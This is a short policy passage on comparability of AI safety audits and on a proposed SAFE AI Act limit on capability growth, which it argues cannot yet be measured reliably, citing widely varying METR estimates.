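If developers decide for themselves what counts as failing, auditors will agree about each company, but readers still won't be able to compare companies, and some developers will choose standards they are sure to meet. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are hard to compare for a similar reason. Regulators could start with common tests where methods are fairly mature, such as simulated break-ins with a yes-or-no outcome, and rely on written arguments about misalignment for now.

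The SAFE AI Act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which nobody yet knows how to measure well. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models varied widely depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed. Under a legal limit, the choice of analysis could determine whether a company was breaking the law.
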